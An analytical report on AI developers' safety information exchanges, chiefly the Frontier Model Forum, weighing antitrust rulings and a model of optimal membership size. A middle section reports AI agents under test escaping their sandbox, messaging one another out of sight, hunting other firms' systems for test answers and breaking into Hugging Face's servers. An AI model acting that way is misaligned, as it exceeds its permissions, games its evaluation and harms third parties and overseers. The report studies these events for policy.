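In *Asnef-Equifax v Ausbanc* (2006), the Court of Justice of the EU considered a register of credit information, which is closer to a safety warning than news is. Asnef-Equifax planned the register so that Spanish lenders could see one another's records of borrowers' debts and missed payments. A Spanish competition tribunal had authorised it for five years, provided that every financial institution could use it for a fee and that it did not reveal which lender had supplied a record. Ausbanc, an association of bank customers, challenged the authorisation.

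The judges found that such a register does not, in principle, restrict competition if it meets three conditions:

- The market is not highly concentrated. With only a few sellers, shared information can reveal each one's position and strategy and make collusion easier.
- Lenders cannot be identified, directly or indirectly.
- Access is not discriminatory, in law or in fact. A lender left out would know less about its borrowers, and new lenders would find it harder to enter.

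The words "in fact" matter for pricing. Charging every member $100,000 a year treats all firms alike on paper, but it could shut out small ones just as the payment AP required did.

A register that fails a condition can still be lawful if it brings real economic benefits, gives consumers a fair share of them, imposes no unnecessary restrictions and leaves substantial competition in place. Consumers as a whole must benefit, so a register can meet this test even if some risky borrowers pay more or are refused a loan.

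In June 2023 the European Commission revised its guidelines on cooperation between competitors and rewrote the chapter on information exchange to reflect such rulings, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Overview of the EU Commission's guidance on information exchange* (2023). Crowell & Moring's *When Talking Things Through Is the Problem, Not the Solution* explains that firms outside an exchange may suffer a significant disadvantage when the information is strategically important and covers a significant share of the market. The guidelines also suggest precautions, including controls on access and use, and "clean teams", separate groups that handle sensitive data so that it does not reach those making commercial decisions (Van Bael & Bellis, 2023).

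The guidelines treat joint standards separately. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *The New EU Horizontal Cooperation Antitrust Rules* (2023) lists six conditions under which competitors can agree on a sustainability standard with little legal risk. Participation must be voluntary and open to any interested competitor, and participants must be free to exceed the standard. They must not exchange commercially sensitive information, and access to the standard must be open and non-discriminatory. Either the standard must have no significant effect on price or quality, or the participants' combined market share must be at most 20 per cent. These conditions suggest what a European regulator might look for if AI developers wrote safety standards together, though they do not cover AI safety as such.

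### What a closed exchange has to show

The American and European cases apply different laws, and neither court listed conditions for safety exchanges. Together, the cases suggest roughly the conditions below, each shown with examples of rules that would probably meet or break it.

| Condition | Likely to meet it | Likely to break it |
|---|---|---|
| Members do not control a competitor's entry | Independent staff check every applicant's security | A member can veto a competitor or waive its fee |
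| Fees do not protect members from competition | Dues rise with revenue | A newcomer pays members for the sales they will lose |
| Outsiders can still compete | Outsiders receive urgent warnings too | Members alone hold something every seller needs |
| Refusals and expulsions serve the exchange's purpose | The exchange suspends a firm that leaked | The exchange expels a firm that cut its prices |
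| Members learn about hazards, not one another's plans | A report describes a weakness and how to test for it | A report gives a release date or a price |

Courts consider whether outsiders can still compete, while the test in club theory is whether excluding them costs more than admitting them. The two tests often agree, but a firm can do well in the market while missing warnings that would protect other people. In the earlier example of three firms, keeping out firm C cost it 20 a year and third parties 180. Firm C could easily compete despite losing 20, so a court would probably find nothing wrong. Competition law also does little for outsiders that do not compete with members, such as a university laboratory that studies AI accidents.

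The two approaches can differ in the opposite direction when a competitor is careless. If admitting a firm would cause more harm through leaks than excluding it would, club theory favours keeping it out even if it then struggles to compete. A court might accept this too, but the exchange would need a security rule that it also applied to its own members, because otherwise the refusal would look like a pretext.

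An exchange's legal risk also depends on its size. In the earlier example of 12 firms whose costs fall when they share, the nine firms outside an exchange of three earn 91 each, while the two outside an exchange of ten earn only about 15 each. Admitting a firm helps that firm but hurts those still outside. An exchange that has admitted most of its industry and refuses the last few firms is therefore the most likely to lose in court, even though its size may be close to the best overall.

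### The dispute over an AI exemption

There are few frontier AI developers, and a reader could often guess which one sent a report, so an exchange among them would have difficulty meeting the first two European conditions. Whether it was lawful would depend more on what information the members shared and which firms they excluded.

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, examines how US antitrust law applies to cooperation among AI labs, including testing one another's models, sharing reports of incidents and near misses, pooling computing power, and agreeing to pause development when a model crosses a danger threshold. He groups the antitrust concerns under restricting output, fixing prices, dividing the market and sharing competitively sensitive information. A joint pause fits most naturally under the first, and an exchange of incident reports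 under the last. Felstead does not list excluding competitors as a separate concern, although it was the issue in both Supreme Court cases.

Felstead's main argument is that uncertainty can stop useful cooperation even if it would be lawful. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, asked the US government in 2024 for guidance on what safety coordination the antitrust laws allow. In guidelines from 2000, the two federal antitrust agencies recognised that collaboration between competitors can benefit consumers, but the guidelines stopped being their joint position in 2024. Felstead proposes new guidance, and legislation modelled on existing frameworks for information sharing and joint research.

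In September 2026, OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, said his company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on a safety framework for several weeks, according to the Greek outlet Infocom. He gave no details. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the industry to jointly slow the development of the most powerful models. Amodei proposed that the government consider an antitrust exemption for safety cooperation, but Lehane thought one was unnecessary. Lawyers had warned that coordination between the large laboratories could count as a restriction of output.

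Both men could be right about different activities. An agreement to slow down limits what the firms produce, so the case for an exemption is strongest there. Sharing information about a jailbreak limits nobody's output, and the rulings give little reason to think it needs an exemption if the reports leave out commercial plans and competitors can join on fair terms. Clear guidance could still help, because a cautious lawyer may otherwise hold back a report that the law allows.

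Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, an AI developer outside the leading group, argued that the leaders' calls for stricter safety could preserve their lead by letting them write the rules for everyone else. Infocom also reports on two bills that OpenAI is said to support. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to submit new models to independent evaluators, and a bill that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar are drafting would let the commerce secretary test models before release. As Infocom describes them, neither bill would settle whether competitors may share their warnings with each other.

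Congress could meet part of Gomez's objection by exempting only what firms tell one another about hazards. Their decisions about whom to admit, and at what price, would remain subject to ordinary antitrust law. A broader exemption could allow developers to exclude competitors as AP's members did, and would then leave an excluded developer with no recourse in court.

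## Documents from AI developers: a small exchange put to the test

Frontier AI developers run their own small exchange through the FMF, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, and these six firms were still the only members in June 2026. The FMF's documents explain the exchange's rules fairly well but give almost no figures on how much members use it.

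### What the six firms agreed

The members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 that covers information-sharing only among themselves. According to the forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, experts and lawyers had spent about a year working out its scope and legal protections. In the meantime, the FMF practised by making sure that researchers at the other firms knew about material members had already published, such as several jailbreaks from Anthropic.

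The agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, especially those related to cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. By February 2026 the members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The FMF had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, requests that could come from either a legitimate researcher or an attacker.

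The exchange limits how members may use shared information. The Frontier Model Forum's brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) lists nine permitted uses, including threat detection, model testing, safety research and repairing a firm's own weaknesses. All nine concern safety or security, but some limits would be hard to enforce. For example, a firm may use shared information to generate training data that closes a known safety gap. If a model trained on that data also answers ordinary questions better, the firm gains on its competitors, and an auditor could not easily tell how much of that gain came from another member's report.

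To join the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), a firm must be able to develop or deploy frontier models at scale. The FMF defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms all others that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months. If the best of those older models scored 60 on the relevant tests, a new one scoring 65 would qualify, even if the current leader scored 90. The FMF chose this broad definition to include more than the few leading firms.

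Under criteria that the Frontier Model Forum had published by September 2024, an applicant must also acknowledge publicly that frontier models pose risks and publish guidelines for managing them. It must support outside safety research, commit to funding the FMF for at least three years, and show that its safety reviews can delay a release. As in the worked example, these criteria favour firms that are likely to have seen a hazard. None of them concerns how well an applicant keeps secrets, although leaks are the strongest theoretical reason for keeping an exchange small. The confidentiality rules may cover secrecy separately.

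Member firms fund the FMF through fees and have representatives on its board. Its public documents do not state the fees, the number of reports or how many each firm sends. They also do not explain what happens to a member that misuses a report or never contributes one. The FMF's brief credits the first year of sharing with "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms" but gives no example that an outsider could check. The FMF could publish the yearly number of reports in each category and the usual delay between a discovery and a report without identifying any firm.

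In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) said it intended to pilot sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies, and in a May brief it said it was working on this. In September the FMF's *Publications* page listed nothing more recent about the exchange, so there was no public sign that the pilot had begun. The new arrangements announced that autumn came from other bodies.

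### Which costs of size the documents show

The FMF's documents mention several problems that could justify a small membership, but they provide evidence for few of them. They stress noise most. The May brief warns that a vague mandate can burden members with information that lacks context, priority or clear relevance. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), given to a House subcommittee, the FMF's executive director likewise asked for a focus on "signal rather than volume". Neither document gives the number of reports or an example of a warning that members missed among trivial ones. The FMF's remedy is to limit the subjects that members report on, which a larger exchange could do too. The brief also warns of the opposite mistake, where information never reaches the people who need it because nobody named them as recipients.

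The documents describe legal and technical safeguards against leaks but report no leak. The risk is real, however, even for a firm with every reason to guard its systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own AI agents broke out of a test in July 2026, gained administrator access to part of the company's cloud systems and read 956 stored secrets. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that these included reports from other FMF members.

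In its May brief, the FMF argues that the value of sharing "erodes quickly" if firms expect it to bring penalties, liability or a competitive disadvantage. The surveys of other industries make this plausible, but the brief does not describe any case of a member withholding a report for these reasons.

There is better evidence for two drawbacks. Drafting the contract took a year, which shows that agreement among a few large firms takes time, though a seventh could sign the existing contract. Unnamed people quoted in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* say that uncertainty about antitrust law has also limited what members share about the copying of their models. Another member would not obviously add to that uncertainty and might reduce it, since the European judges worried most about sharing in markets with few sellers.

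### Six members or seven

Under the earlier formula W(n), the best size for members was nine when each other member had a 2 per cent chance of leaking. Raising that chance to 4 per cent, with nothing else changed, lowers the best size to six.

| Members | Warning | Share of cost | Expected leak loss | Benefit per member, W(n) | Total benefit, nW(n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 59.0 | 7.5 | 23.1 | 28.5 | 113.9 |
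| 5 | 67.2 | 6.0 | 30.1 | 31.1 | 155.5 |
| 6 | 73.8 | 5.0 | 36.9 | **31.9** | 191.2 |
| 7 | 79.0 | 4.3 | 43.4 | 31.3 | 219.1 |
| 8 | 83.2 | 3.8 | 49.7 | 29.8 | 238.1 |
| 9 | 86.6 | 3.3 | 55.7 | 27.5 | **247.7** |
| 10 | 89.3 | 3.0 | 61.5 | 24.8 | 247.7 |

Six remains the best size for any chance of leaking between about 3.6 and 4.5 per cent. This is only an illustration, because nobody has published the chance that an FMF member leaks. We also cannot infer from the FMF's having six members that they expect a 4 per cent risk, because few firms meet the criteria and some that do may not want to join.

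Adding a seventh firm like the others would give each of the existing members 5.2 in better warnings and 0.7 in lower dues, but add 6.5 in leak risk. Each would therefore lose about 0.6, and the six together would lose 3.4. The newcomer would gain 31.3, or 11.3 after subtracting the value of hazards it would have spotted alone, so it could easily compensate them. Total benefit is highest at nine or ten members if outside firms get nothing, and at seven if they can still spot hazards themselves.

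How much a seventh firm would add depends on which hazards it can see. The six would gain from admitting it if its chance of having seen a hazard were above about 22 per cent, or if its chance of leaking were below about 3.7 per cent. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is one candidate outside the FMF. But a developer that trains and tests its models much as the members do may mostly see the same hazards. If it had only a 10 per cent chance of knowing about a hazard the six had missed, each of them would lose 3.2 by admitting it.

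A platform that hosts models from thousands of outside developers may notice failures that no single developer sees. If the platform had a 50 per cent chance of knowing about a hazard that the six had missed, each of the six would gain 7.3. Yet the FMF's criteria favour firms that build frontier models over firms that observe them in other ways.

Dues can hardly affect whether firms of this size join. If FMF membership cost $950,000 a year, ten times Health-ISAC's top rate in 2024, it would be less than a thousandth of 1 per cent of $100 billion. American AI companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and other infrastructure, according to the Hindustan Times report. Removing the running cost from the formula entirely lowers the best size only from six to five.

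Dues are so small for these firms that an exchange cannot use them to deter a careless member. A rebate on dues would not outweigh the fear of an investigation like the one that followed the July 2026 break-out, when Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI and other states asked it to preserve documents. Dues would matter much more to a new company or a university laboratory, and the commitment to three years of funding would matter even more. A waiver for small developers would cost the members little, because each of the six would lose only 0.7 in forgone savings if the seventh firm joined free.

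### Sharing against outsiders who copy models

The most specific account of sharing through the FMF concerns commercial harm as well as safety. In April 2026 the Hindustan Times reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the FMF to detect adversarial distillation. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers normally do this to make smaller versions of their own models, but it becomes adversarial when outsiders do it on a large scale in breach of the owner's terms. OpenAI confirmed it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the FMF declined to comment.

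The firms had strong commercial reasons to cooperate. Copies can undercut them on price, and one person familiar with US officials' estimates told reporters that unauthorised distillation costs American developers billions of dollars in profit each year. There was also a safety reason. Meserole explained that distillation passes on a model's capabilities without its safeguards, and that attackers can use openly released copies without restrictions.

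Sharing is easier when the harm comes from outside the group. Suppose a cheap copy of any one developer's model would cost each of three developers 10 in lost sales, because customers of all three might switch to it. Firm 1 warns firm 2 about a pattern of suspicious accounts, and the warning cuts the chance that someone copies firm 2's model from 30 to 10 per cent. Each of the three firms saves an expected 2. Now suppose the warning concerns a jailbreak that would embarrass only firm 2, which would lose 10 in sales, half of it to firm 1. The same reduction in risk would then cost firm 1 an expected 1.

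The copying case fits this reasoning but does not show that members share most readily when their commercial interests align. Showing that would require comparing the number and speed of reports on copying with those on other subjects, and the FMF does not publish that data. Members were also exchanging jailbreaks before the reports about copying appeared, even though a competitor that fixes one becomes a safer choice for customers. They may not see this as much of a sacrifice, since a jailbreak that works on one model often works on others, and a public scandal could hurt them all.

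The cases where members gain most from sharing may raise the most legal difficulty. Competitors that agree to refuse particular customers resemble AP's members more closely than firms that warn one another about a jailbreak. Meserole asked for guidance on what firms may share under antitrust and export control law, and said that clarity about distillation would be especially valuable.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

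In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets for other developers. Hugging Face was not an FMF member. In the test, called ExploitGym, the agents had to find and exploit weaknesses in software. Some of them used Artifactory, a program that OpenAI ran to supply software packages, to reach the internet and leave one another messages. They then searched other companies' systems for the answers to the test.

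The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An agent reaches the internet without permission, and an OpenAI team notices forbidden internet access and messages between agents |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but staff on call let the test continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security investigation after the agents' activity makes Artifactory crash |
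| By 8 July | OpenAI rebuilds Artifactory and tells its maker, JFrog, about one of the flaws |
| 11 July | Agents run their own code on Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has suffered an attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the attack to its own agents |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes its involvement public |

OpenAI's account records only one warning to another company before 11 July, the notice to JFrog. Axios's summary of OpenAI's longer technical report mentions none to Hugging Face or other developers. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, investigated the case independently. However, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, so their review does not cover the signs from May and June. FMF members could have shared a confidential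 warning through their exchange without it appearing in any of these reports, so we cannot tell whether they did.

The first signs appeared about six weeks before the break-in, but OpenAI did not yet understand them. According to its account, the leaders who handled the July investigation did not know about the agents' message board or how much the agents were communicating. Because a firm cannot warn others in an exchange about a danger it has not recognised, wider membership would probably have helped Hugging Face only if OpenAI's own staff had first reported the episode to someone with a duty to assess it.

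If they had done so in late June, a short notice that agents under test could escape and look for passwords online might have led Hugging Face to search for exposed credentials. The agents later found 14 working ones on the public internet. Cancelling those could have delayed the attack, but the notice might not have stopped it, because the agents also exploited flaws in Hugging Face's software that its maintainers did not yet know about.

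Exclusion can also deprive members of information. Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July, four days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents. If the two companies had shared a channel for reporting live attacks, OpenAI might have recognised its agents' activity sooner. OpenAI's internal systems were still under attack during those four days, and agents gained administrator access to one of them on 19 July.

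Ordinary remedies for exclusion, such as waiving fees for firms that qualify but cannot pay, would not have admitted Hugging Face, which does not appear to build frontier models at the scale the FMF requires. Exclusion caused harm because the rules select firms for what they can build, while Hugging Face was in danger because of what it stored. In a statement in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation but argued that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret". His company's business depends on open sharing, which gives him a reason to favour it, but the company had also just been harmed by another firm's failed test.

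Anthropic and Meta may have had similar incidents to report, since both disclosed in the following weeks that their models had broken into real systems during testing, according to Axios. The May brief recommends voluntary sharing of near misses that fall below the threshold for reporting to an authority. The exchange's categories do not include near misses, although an agent's escape might count as a dangerous capability, since the FMF lists model autonomy as an example.

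### Plans for wider exchanges

After the intrusion, companies and governments proposed several arrangements with broader membership than the FMF's. They differ in what they would share, and several exist only as plans.

| Arrangement | Who takes part | What it covers | Latest reported state |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMF exchange | Six developers | Vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities | Running since March 2025 |
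| SAFE | An alliance of over 120 organisations wrote the proposal | Incidents and near misses | Draft open for comment, August 2026 |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning it; membership undecided | Standards for testing, incident reports and auditors | Planned, September 2026 |
| Singapore's proposed pilot | Interested countries | Serious failures and near misses | Proposed, October 2026 |
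| Paris call | Governments and ten AI companies | Early warnings of serious incidents | Non-binding pledge, November 2026 |

The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) comes closest to being a wide version of the FMF's exchange. Members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group led by the chip company Nvidia, proposed it on 4 August. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, organisations would report incidents and near misses confidentially, notify anyone affected promptly and review each case together. SAFE could then publish reusable tests and guidance, and no single vendor would control the findings. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs expected the near-miss reports to be the most valuable, because the news never covers an agent that tests a boundary and fails.

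The formula suggests that an exchange of 120 members could work for some information but would be disastrous for the rest. If each member has a 4 per cent chance of leaking, the chance that at least one of the other 119 leaks is 99 per cent. The following table uses the same 4 per cent chance to compare working instructions for an attack, whose leak would cause each member a loss of 200, with the lesson from a repaired failure, whose leak would cause each a loss of 10.

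| Members | Benefit per member, attack instructions | Benefit per member, lesson from a repaired failure |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 31.9 | 66.9 |
| 24 | −23.5 | 92.2 |
| 120 | −98.7 | 89.8 |

For lessons, benefit per member peaks at 24, but with 120 members it is only 2.4 lower, so there is little reason to turn anyone away. These figures assume that members write equally frank reports for six readers and for 120. Members would probably be less frank with 120 readers, especially about the near misses that SAFE most wants to collect.

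The Standards Authority for Frontier AI would write rules on reporting, which is different from exchanging reports. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working on a standards body with its competitors (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. According to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026), it is modelled on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves, and the plan does not yet specify its enforcement powers.

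Its membership is unsettled too. According to 李's Chinese account of the report in The Information, *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the planners did not expect to include Meta or many developers of open models in the first round of assessments. The standards could apply to those developers later if their models became capable enough. Some in the industry feared that the body would become a barrier to entry, particularly for developers of open models.

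The September reports describe this authority only as a plan. In a separate agreement on 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary White House Accord on internal controls and outside assessment. In December they promised to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 and to hire an external auditor by the end of December, according to a White House statement quoted in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. These commitments concern each company's own controls and do not show that the authority has opened.

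Under the Accord, the companies will also "meet regularly to establish standards and best practices", according to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. The newsletter suggests that this may ease their antitrust worries, though a lawsuit already accuses four of them of agreeing to slow the improvement of their products. Four of the six signatories belong to the FMF, but xAI and Nvidia do not. Amazon and Microsoft are FMF members but did not sign. Two groups with different members could therefore discuss some of the same subjects, and a warning given in one would not automatically reach the other.

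Singapore's proposal would involve governments. On 28 October its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested that interested countries start with a pilot to test secure ways of sharing information about AI incidents, including near misses, according to The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation*. His model was aviation, where investigators study near misses. He had not announced a start date or named participants, and a pilot would leave open questions such as whether companies would report directly to one another or through their governments.

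The Paris call, a French-led declaration, goes further on paper, committing its signatories to more information sharing and to early warnings of "serious cyber and AI control incidents", according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*. The signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Cohere, but not Google, Meta or the American and Chinese governments, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. An early warning is useful only if it reaches the firms at risk, and Google and Meta are both FMF members.

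### Incumbents' control and depth of trust

The case for a small exchange rests on what its members will tell one another. Six firms can put the engineers who work on a problem in touch with each other, and the FMF says its narrow scope is meant to do this. The firms spent a year agreeing on contracts that protect their trade secrets. Each firm also noticeably affects what the others learn. In the example, if one of six members stops reporting, the chance that a warning reaches the rest falls from 74 to 67 per cent, whereas in a group of 120 one firm's silence would barely change that chance.

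However, the members control the arrangement. They fund it and supervise its staff, and the published criteria leave room for judgment about whether an applicant's safety record is good enough. The documents do not specify who makes that judgment or whether a rejected firm can appeal. The three developers planning the standards authority may also influence which models count as frontier models, and so which competitors have to meet the standards. Rules written by founding members can exclude a competitor even when every clause has a sensible safety purpose.

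Some outside firms prefer not to join. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and argued that each company should answer for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Yet Meta belongs to the FMF and is a party to its sharing agreement. It evidently sees a difference between exchanging warnings with competitors and accepting common rules from them. An exchange may therefore attract more firms if it keeps warnings separate from standards, because a firm can read a warning without agreeing to anyone's standard.

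The members' trust in one another also depends only partly on their control of the exchange. Independent staff could decide which firms to admit while the existing members continued their confidential discussions. SAFE's proposal to represent different kinds of organisation in its governance would do something similar. Members would probably object that they will be less frank if they cannot choose who hears them. As a compromise, they could be allowed to reject a new firm on evidence that it leaks information, but not because it competes with them.

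### Designs with more than one tier

Because attack instructions differ from the lessons drawn from them, an exchange could keep sensitive details within a small core group and release the lessons widely. The core would receive a working jailbreak at once. After the flaw was fixed, the exchange would tell everyone what had failed and how to test for it. This arrangement is useful only if the exchange's staff can describe the failure without giving away the method. They could do so for an agent that found a password in an unprotected file, but perhaps not for a dangerous capability.

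Members also have little direct reason to support the wide release. Suppose publishing a lesson harms each of the six members by 10 units, through embarrassment, and the lesson would be worth 60 to an outside firm that needed it. The six together have a 74 per cent chance of knowing the lesson, so an outside firm gains 44 on average. Publication is worthwhile overall with as few as two such firms, but the members bear all of the harm. They may still agree to publish if they expect an accident elsewhere to lead to strict laws for them all. Otherwise an outside body would have to require publication, which could make members less willing to report to the core.

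A second design gives details immediately to anyone who has to act on them, whether or not they belong to the exchange. OpenAI's notice to JFrog worked this way, and SAFE's draft includes prompt notice to affected organisations. This design assumes that the reporting firm knows who is affected. The maker of a faulty program is easy to identify, but in June nobody could have named Hugging Face as the agents' next target. For such cases the core could send a brief alert to every large host of models and data, without explaining how the agents had escaped.

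The FMF's planned pilot points to a third design, in which other developers join as guests and receive only some categories of information. Guests might get threat indicators, which lose their value quickly and are easy to share, while only full members see details of dangerous capabilities. Guests could become full members after a year or two of useful reports and no leaks. The number of reports is a poor guide to a firm's candour, so it would be fairer to judge guests by how well they protect what they receive and whether they answer when another member asks about a particular hazard.

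The FMF could also connect its core to existing bodies, such as the ISACs for banks and hospitals, which would pass on whatever their members need. Meserole argued that strengthening trusted channels would be faster and more effective than creating new ones. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, by contrast, called for a new information sharing and analysis centre, partly to address distillation. Links between existing bodies would reach thousands of organisations without giving each of them access to the core. They would also depend on the staff who connect them, because one person who releases too much could cause a leak in every sector, and releasing too little would leave hospitals and town councils no better informed.
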